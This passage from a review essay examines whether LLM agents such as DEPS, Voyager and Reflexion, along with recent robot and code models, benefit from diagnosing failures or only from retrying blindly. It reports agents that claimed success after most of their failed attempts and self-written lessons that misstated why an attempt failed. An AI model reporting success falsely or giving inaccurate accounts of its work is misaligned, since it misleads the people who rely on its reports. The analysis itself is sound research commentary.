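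Something other than knowledge of the failures may have helped, though. Each new plan continued the same game with the same inventory, and leftover materials help a blind retry too. The formula also gives every attempt a full time limit, whereas all the rounds shared one. It overestimates the success of blind retrying because the tasks within a group differ in difficulty. The starting rates for the hardest groups are also very uncertain, because 0.6 percent of about 390 runs is only two or three successes. If the true rate was 1.5 percent, at least one of eight blind attempts would succeed 11 percent of the time, close to what DEPS achieved.

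Without the selector, DEPS completed 4.6 percent of the iron-stage tasks, almost exactly the calculated rate for blind retrying, and 5.7 percent of the complex-tool tasks. So the explanations alone did not produce the large excess over blind retrying in these groups. The agent also needed to choose a good next step, which left it more time for the rest of the task.

Comparisons with other planners are not much easier to interpret. Averaged over all tasks, DEPS without the selector succeeded 39.4 percent of the time, against 21.6 percent for a version of Inner Monologue adapted to Minecraft. But that version ran on text-davinci-03, while DEPS ran on Codex, a language model for writing code. Code as Policies is a fairer comparison because it also ran on Codex, and it averaged 25.8 percent. The example program in its prompt has loops that repeat an action until the item is in the inventory,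 so Code as Policies comes closer than the other baselines to a test of plain retrying. It nearly matched DEPS without the selector on simple tools, at 60 percent against 66, but fell far behind on hunting and food, at 9 percent against 46. The two planners differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to DEPS's explanations.

Wang, Cai and colleagues did not test DEPS in Minecraft with only the explainer removed. The closest comparison is in the paper's appendix, where they ran three planners using the same model on ten ALFWorld tasks, five times each. A planner that never revised its first plan succeeded in 10 percent of runs, one that could replan succeeded in 52 percent, and DEPS, which added explanations, succeeded in 76 percent. Replanning without the explainer therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the improvement, and the explainer seems to account for much of the rest.

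Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the explainer. Wang, Cai and colleagues say in one passage that the simpler replanner gets text feedback, but in another they credit the difference to descriptions and explanations together. The improvement was also limited to tasks that involved cleaning, cooling or heating something. On cooling tasks, the success rate rose from 30 to 100 percent. The example in DEPS's prompt is about putting a cool tomato in a cabinet, and it includes a failure because the tomato is not cool. One of the two cooling tasks in the test was to put a cool tomato on a countertop, so the model may have been following the example more than working out the problem.

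In a third test, on short tasks with a simulated robot arm, DEPS and a planner with no explanations both scored 80 percent.

### Voyager

Voyager replans by rewriting a whole program. The prompt for each rewrite includes three kinds of feedback: messages that the game functions send while the program runs, errors from the interpreter that executes the code, and a critique from a separate call to GPT-4, which judges from the agent's inventory and surroundings whether it has completed the task. In one of the critic's worked examples, the agent has six planks, four sticks and a crafting table but has not made the required pickaxe. The critique in that example is to craft one at the table from three planks and two sticks.

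When GPT-4 writes its next program, the prompt may contain the missing ingredient, the line of code that failed and a recipe for finishing the task. GPT-4 still has to turn these into a working program, but in many cases the researchers have already explained what went wrong in hand-written messages.

The agent also does not decide when to give up, because the scaffold drops a task after four rounds. GPT-4 proposes the tasks, and it occasionally suggested impossible ones, such as making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. A fixed limit can be a sensible way to deal with such tasks, but an agent that moves on after reaching it has not necessarily recognised that the task is impossible.

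Wang, Xie and colleagues found that removing the critic reduced the number of different items the agent discovered by 73 percent, more than removing either of the other kinds of feedback, and they call it the most important of the three. This result doesn't show how much the critic's advice helped, because removing the critic also removed the check for success. Without that check, the agent spent all four rounds on every task, including tasks it had completed in the first. The experiments allowed 160 rounds, so it could attempt at most 40 tasks. The check also determines which programs Voyager saves for later use. An agent that retried blindly but stopped once it succeeded would have avoided much of this waste. To measure what the advice contributed, the researchers would have had to remove it and keep the check.

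Wang, Xie and colleagues removed the game messages and the interpreter errors one at a time, and the agent found fewer items in both cases. This suggests that the content of the feedback was useful. However, at temperature zero, less feedback in the prompt probably also made GPT-4's next program more like its last one, so less variety may explain some of the loss. The researchers did not run a blind-retry control. A good one would have kept the four rounds and the success check, raised the temperature so that the programs varied, and left out the messages, errors and advice.

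Another of their comparisons shows that feedback alone was not enough. They adapted Reflexion to Minecraft and gave it all three kinds of feedback, including the critic. In three runs of up to 160 rounds, it never made a wooden tool. Voyager made one in about six rounds, and still needed only about seven without its library of saved programs. The main remaining difference was that Reflexion was told to explore and get as many items as possible, whereas Voyager worked on a series of specific tasks suited to what it already had. When the researchers replaced this series with randomly chosen items, the number of items Voyager discovered fell by 93 percent. Much of its success therefore came from attempting tasks within its reach, which reduces the need to recover from failure.

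### Robot agents in 2026

Recent robot agents handle a wider range of failures, and some of the research separates retrying from other kinds of recovery. Retrying is still important. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a robot arm with a language model that works within a fixed graph of task steps. Of the recovery mechanisms the researchers removed, retrying made the biggest difference, because many failures were transient. A retry could mean choosing another feasible grasp after the motion-planning software had rejected one. The language model also helped. On one task, the full system succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a fixed script. But the same model without the graph did worse than the full system on every task.

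A written record of a failure can be useful even if the agent only tries again. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot model that keeps notes on what it has done. After a failed grasp, it can note that it does not have the object, reopen the gripper and repeat the grasp. Without the notes, it could stay stuck until time ran out. Nobody had programmed this recovery separately. The robot uses the same means as before, but first restores the conditions they need to work.

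*VLCP* (2026) is closer to Voyager because the model rewrites the robot's control code during the task. In 75 pick-and-place runs, the robot recovered from 27.3 percent of the failures. The researchers read the recoveries and found that the model had diagnosed the miss in the code it wrote. Their baseline is a robot that never looks again after it starts, so its recovery rate is zero by construction. The comparison shows that looking again helps, but not whether a newly sampled program would have done as well as one based on a diagnosis.

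Other systems make the choice between retrying and changing means explicit. In *FRAMES* (2026), a humanoid robot's recovery agent receives a record of the failed subtask and the evidence that it failed. The agent can then retry with different settings, choose a corrective approach or hand movement, release an unstable contact or ask for more observations. The last option lets it gather enough evidence before committing to a diagnosis. In *Recova* (2026), agents diagnose a failure, choose an existing correction or develop a new one, check that it worked and save it. If they have no suitable correction, a person demonstrates one.

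Recova's robots can reuse such solutions later. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Trials and Errors* that robots run by language models tend to repeat their mistakes because each attempt starts afresh. To address this, their method, reflective test-time planning, adds reflection at three points. Before acting, the agent generates several possible actions and scores them. After acting, it uses feedback on the result to update both the model that scores actions and the policy that chooses them. Later, it reassesses earlier decisions in light of what happened, because a bad choice may only become apparent many steps afterwards.

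The updates change the models' weights while the robot is in use. In Inner Monologue, DEPS and Voyager, by contrast, everything the agent learns from a failure has to fit in a prompt or a saved program. The method also makes the distinction between prompted agents and trained policies less sharp, because a written reflection can become training data. Scoring actions beforehand could help an agent avoid a failure, but a score can come from recognising a familiar situation as well as from working out what an action would cause. Better performance alone would not show which the agent was doing.

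Robot models that turn images and instructions directly into movements are still much worse at recovering from failures than at completing ordinary tasks. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) starts such models from situations in which a robot has already failed. Their success rates fell well below their usual levels, and fell most when recovery required more reasoning about the state of the scene. Training on recoveries helped only a little with failures that came up during normal tasks.

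*LEAF* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether a robot agent can find out what went wrong. Language-model agents control the robot themselves, and the tasks contain traps with hidden causes. The researchers took failed first attempts and started new agents from the same point with different amounts of information. Some agents learned only that the attempt had failed (placebo feedback). Others also got the measured error, the hidden cause or the solution. Because all the agents started from the same failures, differences in luck or leftover progress explain the results less easily than in DEPS.

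On traps that were hard to see, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never succeeded at first. It succeeded 13 percent of the time when prompted to verify every condition of the goal, and 88 percent of the time when told the hidden cause. So the model could usually find a way around an obstacle once it knew what the obstacle was, but it rarely identified the obstacle on its own. The planner in the heavy-block case of 2022 had the same kind of help.

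The agents often did not realise they had failed. In two tasks with visually subtle failures, they claimed success after 85 percent of their failed attempts. They noticed that something looked odd, then explained it away. When they accidentally undid a completed step, they restored all the lost progress in only 10 to 32 percent of cases. Inner Monologue had dealt with this problem through progress reports that listed, after every movement, which parts of the goal were still met. In LEAF, the agents had to check for themselves. The hardest traps required them to form a hypothesis and test it by touching the doubtful surface with the gripper.

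## Lessons written after failure: Reflexion

DEPS and Voyager repair a plan while the game is still running, whereas Reflexion does so after the attempt ends. The scaffold resets the environment, and the agent retries the whole task with its written lesson about the failure in the prompt. Shinn, Labash and Gopinath (2023), in *Code for the approach proposed in Reflexion*, call an early version "a simple retry technique" for use with other agent designs. This description leaves open how much the lesson adds to the retry, but Reflexion's experiments have better controls for measuring that than those on DEPS or Voyager.

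### How the loop works

Reflexion has an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator, which may be another model or an ordinary program, scores the attempt, usually as a pass or a fail. After a fail, the self-reflection model, also a language model, reads the record of the attempt and writes the lesson. In symbols, if τₜ is the record of trial *t*:

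*r*ₜ = *M*_E(τₜ)

*sr*ₜ = *M*_SR(τₜ, *r*ₜ, *mem*)

*mem* ← the last Ω lessons in (*mem*, *sr*ₜ)

Here *r* is the score, *sr* is the lesson and *mem* is the memory that goes into the actor's next prompt. Ω is the number of lessons the memory can hold, which was three in the household and question-answering tests and one in the programming tests. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

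When an attempt with thirty actions fails, the fail signal does not identify which action caused the failure. Shinn and colleagues want the lesson to identify that action and propose a different one for next time. They call the lesson a "semantic" gradient signal, by analogy with the gradient used in training, which gives the direction in which to adjust a network's weights.

Resetting the environment makes the results easier to interpret, because only the text carries over between trials, with no leftover materials as in DEPS. But it also makes some lessons more useful than they would be in a setting that can't be reset, such as a real kitchen where a robot has dropped an egg. Every object goes back to where it was, so a note about where the agent saw something is still true in the next trial.

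An example in *Retroformer* (2023), a follow-up that trains a separate model to write the lessons, shows why repeating the task in every prompt matters. The task is to heat a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but the stored lesson begins by resolving to "find a different task to complete". The scaffold restates the task after the lesson, and the agent starts looking for a mug anyway, so its persistence with the goal does not come from its own stated plan.

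### Household tasks

Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The actor was GPT-3, prompted with ReAct, which has the model alternate between written thoughts and actions. Since ALFWorld signals only when a task is complete, the researchers wrote a rule for detecting failure. The scaffold stopped a trial if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions.

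Over 12 trials, the agent that wrote lessons completed 130 of the 134 tasks, or 97 percent. This was 22 percentage points more than the baseline, which also reset the room and tried again after a failure but wrote no lesson. In Shinn and colleagues' published code, switching off the memory produces this baseline. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, so a few more attempts would probably not have closed the gap.

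However, the baseline may have been a weak form of blind retrying. According to *Retroformer*, the earlier ReAct and Reflexion experiments ran at temperature zero. If that includes the ALFWorld runs, the baseline's attempts at a task would have been nearly identical, whereas even a wrong lesson would probably have changed the next attempt.

According to Shinn and colleagues, one of the two ways the memory helped was by letting the agent spot an early mistake in a long attempt. In many of the baseline's failures, the agent believed it was holding an object it had never picked up, and acted on that belief for the rest of the trial. Reflexion eliminated almost all of these cases. This is some evidence that the agent usefully diagnosed its failures, since it had to stop relying on a false belief about the room.

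The other benefit is that the agent could search a room over several trials. Suppose a mug is in one of twelve cupboards and the agent has time to open four per trial. If it remembers which ones it has opened, it will find the mug by the third trial. If it picks four at random each time, it has a 70 percent chance of finding the mug in three trials, and if it always opens the same four, its chance stays at 33 percent no matter how many trials it gets. A program that ticks cupboards off a list could provide the same benefit as remembering. Shinn and colleagues attribute the jump between the first two trials to both benefits and the slow rise afterwards to the agent balancing them, so we can't tell from the total of 130 how much came from diagnosis and how much from record-keeping.

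### Questions with a known answer

The next test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The evaluator reported whether each answer matched the correct one. Agents that retried without lessons solved none of the questions they had failed the first time, even though they ran at temperature 0.7, which should have produced some variety.

That is a surprisingly bad result for blind retrying. The ReAct agents failed at least 61 of the 100 questions at first. If an agent retried 61 questions three times each, with a 2 percent chance of success per retry, the chance that all 183 retries would fail is about 1 in 40. Either almost all the failures were systematic for these models, or the new attempts differed less than expected at that temperature.

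A more useful comparison separates the effect of the lesson from the effect of the information it is based on. Shinn and colleagues gave the agent the relevant passages, so that it only had to reason about them. One version also included the agent's last attempt in the prompt. Adding a written lesson to this version raised the success rate by a further 8 percentage points. The lesson drew on no other facts about the failure, so the benefit must have come from analysing the old attempt and writing down the result. This is evidence against the view that the agent needs only a record of what it did.

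The eight-point difference amounts to eight questions, though, and writing a lesson takes an extra call to the model. The researchers did not compare the lesson with a text of similar length that contained no diagnosis, or with a lesson from another question. They also relied on an evaluator that knew the answers, which a person with a real question does not have.

Being told that an answer is wrong can be a large hint. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to say which of two singers, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty, has been in more bands. It answers Doherty, and the evaluator marks this wrong. On the second trial, the agent writes that both men have been in seven bands, yet concludes that Craig has been in more. Because there were only two possible answers, ruling out Doherty was enough, and the evaluator marks the new answer correct even though the agent's reasoning does not support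 it.

### Programs and tests

For programming tasks, the evaluator was a set of up to six unit tests, each of which ran the code on a sample input and checked the output. The model wrote the tests itself before the loop started, and the computer ran them. If the program failed, the model wrote a lesson and then a new program. If it passed, the scaffold submitted it for grading by the benchmark's own hidden tests.

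Reflexion's main result was on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, where it solved 91 percent, compared with 80.1 percent for GPT-4 alone. But GPT-4 had only one attempt at each problem, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the extra attempts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) later found in *AI Agents That Matter* that simply retrying at gradually higher temperatures matched the best agent designs they tested on HumanEval, including Reflexion. Reflexion also solved 15 percent of 40 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, double GPT-4's score, but the difference was only three problems.

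Shinn and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust. They removed the tests and the written lessons separately. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | No written lesson | Written lesson |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60 (GPT-4, one attempt) | 52 |
| Tests | 60 | 68 |

The version with tests but no lessons solved 60 percent of the problems, the same as a single attempt. It could try again after a failure, and it received detailed error messages from Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. This suggests that retrying with outside hints was not enough. Shinn and colleagues report that the tests and the compiler caught the errors, but that the agent's repairs did not reflect what they had found. Adding a written lesson between the error and the repair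 raised the score to 68 percent.

This comparison is the strongest early evidence that the written lessons matter, because the agents with and without them both had tests, error messages and further attempts.

The difference is still small, at 34 problems against 30. Even if the lessons fixed four problems and broke none, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The lessons may also have helped without being accurate. An agent that sees its failed program tends to write nearly the same one again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that written reflection weakens this tendency in small code models, but not by enough to beat starting afresh without the old program. The Rust experiment did not include fresh starts.

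Without tests, written lessons lowered the score from 60 to 52 percent. The agent could not tell when its program was right, so it had to keep revising until the rounds ran out, and Shinn and colleagues report that it made harmful edits. A model asked to explain a failure may well find fault with a correct program. The lessons helped only when a check had first established that the program needed repair. The model wrote the tests used for this check, but the result came from running the code, not from the model's own judgment.

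Reflexion also needs a reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it solved 77.1 percent, while GPT-4 alone solved 80.1 percent. Shinn and colleagues blame tests that were too easy to pass. The agent submitted a program without further work once it passed the agent's own tests, and 16.3 percent of the MBPP programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

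That explains why Reflexion gained so little on MBPP, but not why it did worse than a single attempt. An agent that submits a wrong first program scores the same as one with no loop. Unless its first attempts happened to be worse than the baseline's, the agent could only score lower by turning correct programs into wrong ones. The paper's figures suggest that it had many opportunities to do this. When an MBPP program failed the agent's tests, the program was correct 59 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues hoped that the agent would notice a faulty test and leave the program alone, but on MBPP it would have had to do so in more than half of the cases that it went on to repair.

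### Where lessons did not help

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because it was not improving. The lessons it wrote were not helpful. The researchers explain that ALFWorld shows the agent what it can do by listing the drawers and shelves in the room's description, whereas WebShop requires it to come up with a precise search query. Wikipedia also requires search queries, but they can be less exact.

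Reflexion did best when the agent could see the alternatives and had to pick one, and badly when the agent had to come up with one itself. This failure matters for whether the agent can find means that nobody named. A WebShop lesson printed in *Retroformer* has the same weakness. It mentions that the agent went over the customer's budget and that the first search results were not good, but it does not suggest another search.

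Lessons also did not help a weaker model. StarChat-beta, a small open model for writing code, solved 26 percent of the HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues conclude that the ability to specify corrections emerges in larger, stronger models. Their question-answering results fit this only loosely. With the relevant passages supplied, GPT-4 improved by 12 points, from 68 to 80 percent, while the older text-davinci-003 improved by 17, from 60 to 77. A stronger model may write better lessons, but it also has fewer failures to learn from, and the questions it still gets wrong are probably harder.

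### The desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues illustrate Reflexion with an ALFWorld task in which the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent looks through the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where it finds a mug and a desk lamp. It takes the mug and now only has to switch on the lamp.

Instead, the agent decides it needs to find a desk lamp. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the game returns "Nothing happens". It then goes to desk 2, which has an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. The agent writes that it has found a desk lamp and tries to use it. Nothing happens, so it tries again with the same result, and the trial fails.

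The record shows that the agent failed because it tried to use the lamp at a desk that did not have one. But in its lesson, the agent blames the order of its steps, saying it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1, and plans to go there, find the lamp, and then look for the mug.

On the second trial, the agent goes straight to desk 1. It again writes that it needs to take a mug and then use a lamp, the order its lesson had rejected. It takes the mug, switches on the lamp and completes the task. In *ExpeL* (2023), another agent completes a task with the same wording by planning the same order, so the order was not the problem.

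The note about desk 1 was true and probably useful. It meant the agent didn't have to search the drawers, and it may have helped it keep track of the lamp's location once it had the mug. The explanation of the failure was false, and the agent succeeded without following it. The agent had also been at the lamp's desk in the first trial, with the mug in its hand, and it failed because it walked away. The explanation is therefore wrong even if going to that desk first counts as a way of finding the lamp first.

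The paper's caption repeats the agent's explanation as fact, stating that the agent recognised it should have looked for the lamp before the mug and then corrected its reasoning. A reader who saw only the lesson and the next attempt would probably agree, because the lesson sounds sensible and the attempt succeeded. To find out which part of the lesson helped, an experimenter could keep the sentence about desk 1 and delete the one about the order, then do the reverse, and run each version many times.

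A second example in the paper has the same problem. The agent must name the role in the television comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* for which one of the actors in the film *Grown-Ups* is best known. It finds the film's cast, which includes Sam Kelly, but then looks up Gorden Kaye, who starred in the comedy and was not in the film. It answers with Kaye's role, which is wrong. The printed lesson is that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had already done. On the second trial, the agent looks up Sam Kelly instead and answers correctly.

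These are only two cases, but Shinn and colleagues chose them to show the method working. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and also found that the lessons tended to restate earlier misconceptions on difficult problems, though Reflexion still raised the scores.

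## Does informed retrying beat blind retrying?

A small code-writing model in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* solved 56.6 percent of a set of Python problems on its first attempt. With up to eight more tries at each problem it had failed, its score rose to 68.8 percent when the prompt included its failed program and the test results, and to 74.9 percent when it had no information about its failures.

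When retrying with feedback is compared with a single attempt, the measured benefit of the feedback includes any gain that another try would have produced without it. In this case, that makes harmful feedback look helpful. Reflexion's best-known programming result relies on this kind of comparison.

### What a fair control holds equal

For a fair comparison, the informed agent and the blind one should get the same number of attempts and ideally start from the same failures. If each makes its own first attempt, one may happen to fail on harder problems than the other.

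Giving informed and blind agents the same number of attempts favours the informed agent, because it uses extra computation to write and read diagnoses. Researchers usually measure this computation in tokens, the words or parts of words that language models read and write.

Both agents should also run at the same temperature, set above zero so that blind retries vary. Raising the temperature can also make each attempt worse, so if the temperatures differ, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the feedback.

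Finally, both agents need the same access to a checker that can tell when an answer is right. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, a workshop paper by Simhadri (2026), shows how much this can matter. Simhadri ran several agent designs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the tasks was FEVER, in which the agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. A single attempt was right 62.2 percent of the time, a majority vote among three attempts 63.3 percent, and a version of Reflexion 78.4 percent.

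But the scaffold gave Reflexion up to seven trials and stopped as soon as its answer was correct, whereas the majority vote was taken without using the correct answer. Under Reflexion's stopping rule, an agent that tried the three possible labels in turn would have scored 100 percent. Simhadri warns that the accuracy would be lower, and the cost different, in a real application where the answer isn't known in advance.

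In a fairer comparison from the same paper, the model checked one finished attempt for errors and revised its answer without seeing the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this raised accuracy from 75.7 to 85.9 percent. Voting among three attempts reached only 79.2 percent and used more than twice as many tokens. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, however, revision was worse than voting on one benchmark and about equal on the other. Rereading its work can help an agent find arithmetic errors, but it can't supply facts the agent never looked up.

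### Early tests on programs and puzzles

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with an equal number of independent samples. The model wrote several programs for a task, and each was tested. For each program that failed, the model wrote an explanation of the fault together with a repaired program. If it started with ten programs and repaired each once, the control was twenty programs written from scratch. All samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.8.

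On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with ten programs and one repair each as it did with 20 fresh programs. With two programs and ten repairs each, it did slightly worse than with 22 fresh programs. Varied starting points mattered more than many repairs, probably because at least one of ten programs is likely to be close to correct. The older GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from repair on APPS as a whole. These comparisons did not count the text of the repairing model's explanations, but Olausson and colleagues report that the overall trends were the same when they counted tokens.

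The researchers then changed who wrote the explanations. GPT-3.5 beat blind sampling on APPS when GPT-4 explained its errors. They also collected explanations from 16 people for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6 percent of the time with a human explanation and 33.3 percent with its own. So GPT-4 could use a good diagnosis, but its own were often inaccurate, which limited its repairs.

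Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested GPT-4 on 100 small networks, and it coloured 16 correctly on the first attempt. When an ordinary program checked each answer and GPT-4 had up to 15 further rounds, the total rose to about 40. The total was almost the same whether the program reported only that the answer was wrong, named one pair of clashing points or listed every clash. GPT-4 also solved 40 when it made 15 independent guesses for each network and the program picked out any correct one.

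When GPT-4 judged its own colourings instead of relying on the checker, the score fell to 1 out of 100. GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks, but it recognised none of them as correct.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to three more puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, the model plans moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic but replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words, such as "succumb" for an action. The table gives the percentage of 100 puzzles that GPT-4 solved. Every column after the first shows results obtained with a reliable checker.

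| Puzzle | One attempt | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told all errors | 15 blind guesses | 25 blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Twenty-five blind guesses beat 15 rounds of every kind of feedback on three of the four puzzles. The blind guesses could also take less compute, even though there were more of them, because the prompts for agents with feedback contained all their earlier answers, so the total amount of text they read grew much faster.

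In their 2024 paper, Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound checker. That is a fair reading of three rows but not of Blocksworld, where diagnostic feedback clearly helped GPT-4 repair its plans. Naming the first error raised the score to 87 percent, 27 points more than saying only that the plan was wrong and 15 points more than 25 blind guesses.

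Feedback did not help GPT-4 in Mystery Blocksworld, where the messages identified the same faults as in ordinary Blocksworld but in disguised wording. A planner such as STRIPS would do equally well on both versions, because it uses only the logic of the actions. GPT-4 seems to have needed familiar words to use the feedback. However, it solved so few of the disguised puzzles that a small benefit would be hard to see.

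### Four kinds of retry

Neither group separated the effect of seeing the failed answer from the effect of learning what was wrong with it. Yuvraj Verma's *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (July 2026) did, using 378 short Python problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. The paper tested three Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They are tiny by current standards, and each ran on a single consumer graphics card.

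Each model first answered every problem once at temperature zero. For the problems it failed, it had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8 under each of four conditions:

- In blind retrying, the model received the original problem again and nothing else.
- In the placebo condition, the prompt also contained the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- In the feedback condition, the prompt contained the failed program, an input on which it had failed, the expected output and the actual output.
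- In the reflection condition, the model received the same feedback and an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

All four conditions started from the same failures, and a model stopped working on a problem once it solved it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the end and the number of tokens the smallest and largest models wrote.

| Condition | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Tokens, 1.5 billion | Tokens, 7 billion |
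|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 | 63,000 | 49,000 |
| Placebo | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 | 90,000 | 59,000 |
| Feedback | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 129,000 | 55,000 |
| Reflection | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 345,000 | 122,000 |

The smallest model scored 6.1 points lower in all three informed conditions than in blind retrying, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Telling a model which test had failed gave no measurable improvement over the placebo at any model size. With the largest model, reflection solved three more problems than blind retrying (0.8 points), which is not a statistically significant difference, and it used two and a half times as many tokens.

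If anything, the design favoured the informed models, because the failing inputs in the prompt came from the same tests used for scoring. Verma also matched the number of attempts rather than tokens, so the blind model could have had more tries with the same number of tokens.

### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to stay close to it. Verma measured this by comparing the text of each program with the one before. When the prompt showed the failed program, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous program, depending on the model and condition, compared with 2 to 14 percent of blind retries. An anchored model is a little like Köhler's dog at the fence, in that it has the information it needs to give up the direct approach but keeps making small variations on it.

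Verma also tried adding correct programs for two other problems, to test whether longer prompts alone confuse small models. This had no detectable effect, which suggests the harm comes from the model's own failed attempt. Asking the model to reflect reduced the share of near-copies by about a third.

Anchoring should do less damage when the first program is nearly right, since small edits may then be enough. The results fit this. Verma repeated the experiment with two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, which solved only 20 percent of the problems at first, scored 13.8 points lower in the placebo condition than with blind retrying. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, which solved 61 percent at first, scored 4.5 points lower. Across six configurations, better first attempts went with smaller losses, with a correlation of 0.96. However, six is a small sample,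 and four of the configurations use models from the Qwen family. The trend is also only about the harm from seeing the old program, and does not show that stronger models benefit from the feedback.

The prompt contained the failed program in the placebo, feedback and reflection conditions, so the experiment can't show whether a diagnosis would help without that program. Reflexion's household agents worked roughly that way, with prompts that included a lesson from the old attempt but no full record of it.

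Small models can sometimes use information about failed tests. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) selected 290 cases in which a model with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights had failed a Python problem eight times out of eight. Each method then had four more attempts at every case. Blind retrying solved 26. When shown its failed program, the model solved only 8, or 11 with some generic advice added. When shown the program and facts from the failed tests, it solved 26, the same as blind retrying.

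In this experiment, the facts offset the harm of showing the old program but gave no further advantage. Even this is uncertain, because the facts helped more than the generic advice here but less in a small separate sample. İşcan and Verma agree that reading their own failed code does not help small models beat blind retrying.

### Stronger code models

Repair seems to compare better with blind sampling when the model is larger. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave four models up to five attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval problems, either by repair, with the previous program and its error messages in the prompt, or by blind sampling, without them. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, solved 76.8 percent of the problems by repair and 79.9 percent by blind sampling. For the three stronger models, repair did as well as blind sampling or better. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion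 parameters, solved 93.3 percent by repair and 90.9 percent by blind sampling, Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6 and 86.0 percent, and Qwen3 solved 92.7 percent either way.

However, the repairing models ran at temperature zero and the blindly retrying ones at 0.8. The lower temperature may have improved the repairing models' first attempts, but it may also have made their later attempts less varied, so it is not clear which side the mismatch favoured. Arimbur notes that a proper test would need repair at a higher temperature. The two methods also differed by only four problems for Llama 3.3 and six for Scout.

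Repair used fewer tokens than blind retrying with all four models, and less than half as many with Llama 3.3. But this comparison also looks unfair, because repair stopped at the first correct program, whereas the blind method seems to have drawn five samples for every problem, even those it had already solved. With Llama 3.3, the blind method used 231,000 tokens, or about 280 for each of 820 samples. If it had stopped at the first correct program, it would have needed roughly 250 samples and 70,000 tokens, compared with the 112,000 tokens that repair used.

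Another part of the experiment suggests that stronger models benefit more from diagnosing their errors. Arimbur asked some models to work out what the error message meant, what had caused the error and how to fix it before they wrote any code. After two repairs, Llama 3.3 had gained 12.2 points with this prompt and 6.7 with one that supplied the same failed program and error message but didn't ask for a diagnosis. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 11.6 and 9.8. The extra gain would have to come from the diagnosis or from the additional text the model wrote. But Llama 3.3's first attempts, which should have been identical, varied by three points between these runs, so some of the gain may be noise.

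### Agents that start a whole task again

In the programming tests, the model could see its entire failed answer. An agent that shops online or searches a house instead produces a long series of actions, which methods such as Reflexion reduce to a short lesson. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such lessons help more than simply starting again.

The experiment used three small commercial models, each with up to six trials per task. All methods shared the same first trial. If it failed, the scaffold reset the task, and the agent tried again either with its written lessons or with no memory of the failure. The tasks came from the simulated shop WebShop and from MiniWoB, a set of short tasks on simple web pages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

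| Model | MiniWoB, blind | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, blind | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion beat blind retrying in four of the six settings and did worse in two. The clearest gain was 16 points, by GPT-5.4 nano in WebShop, where the original Reflexion agent had not improved. Bai and colleagues matched the number of trials but not the number of tokens, and Reflexion makes extra model calls to write its lessons. A blind agent with the same token budget might have closed some of the smaller gaps.

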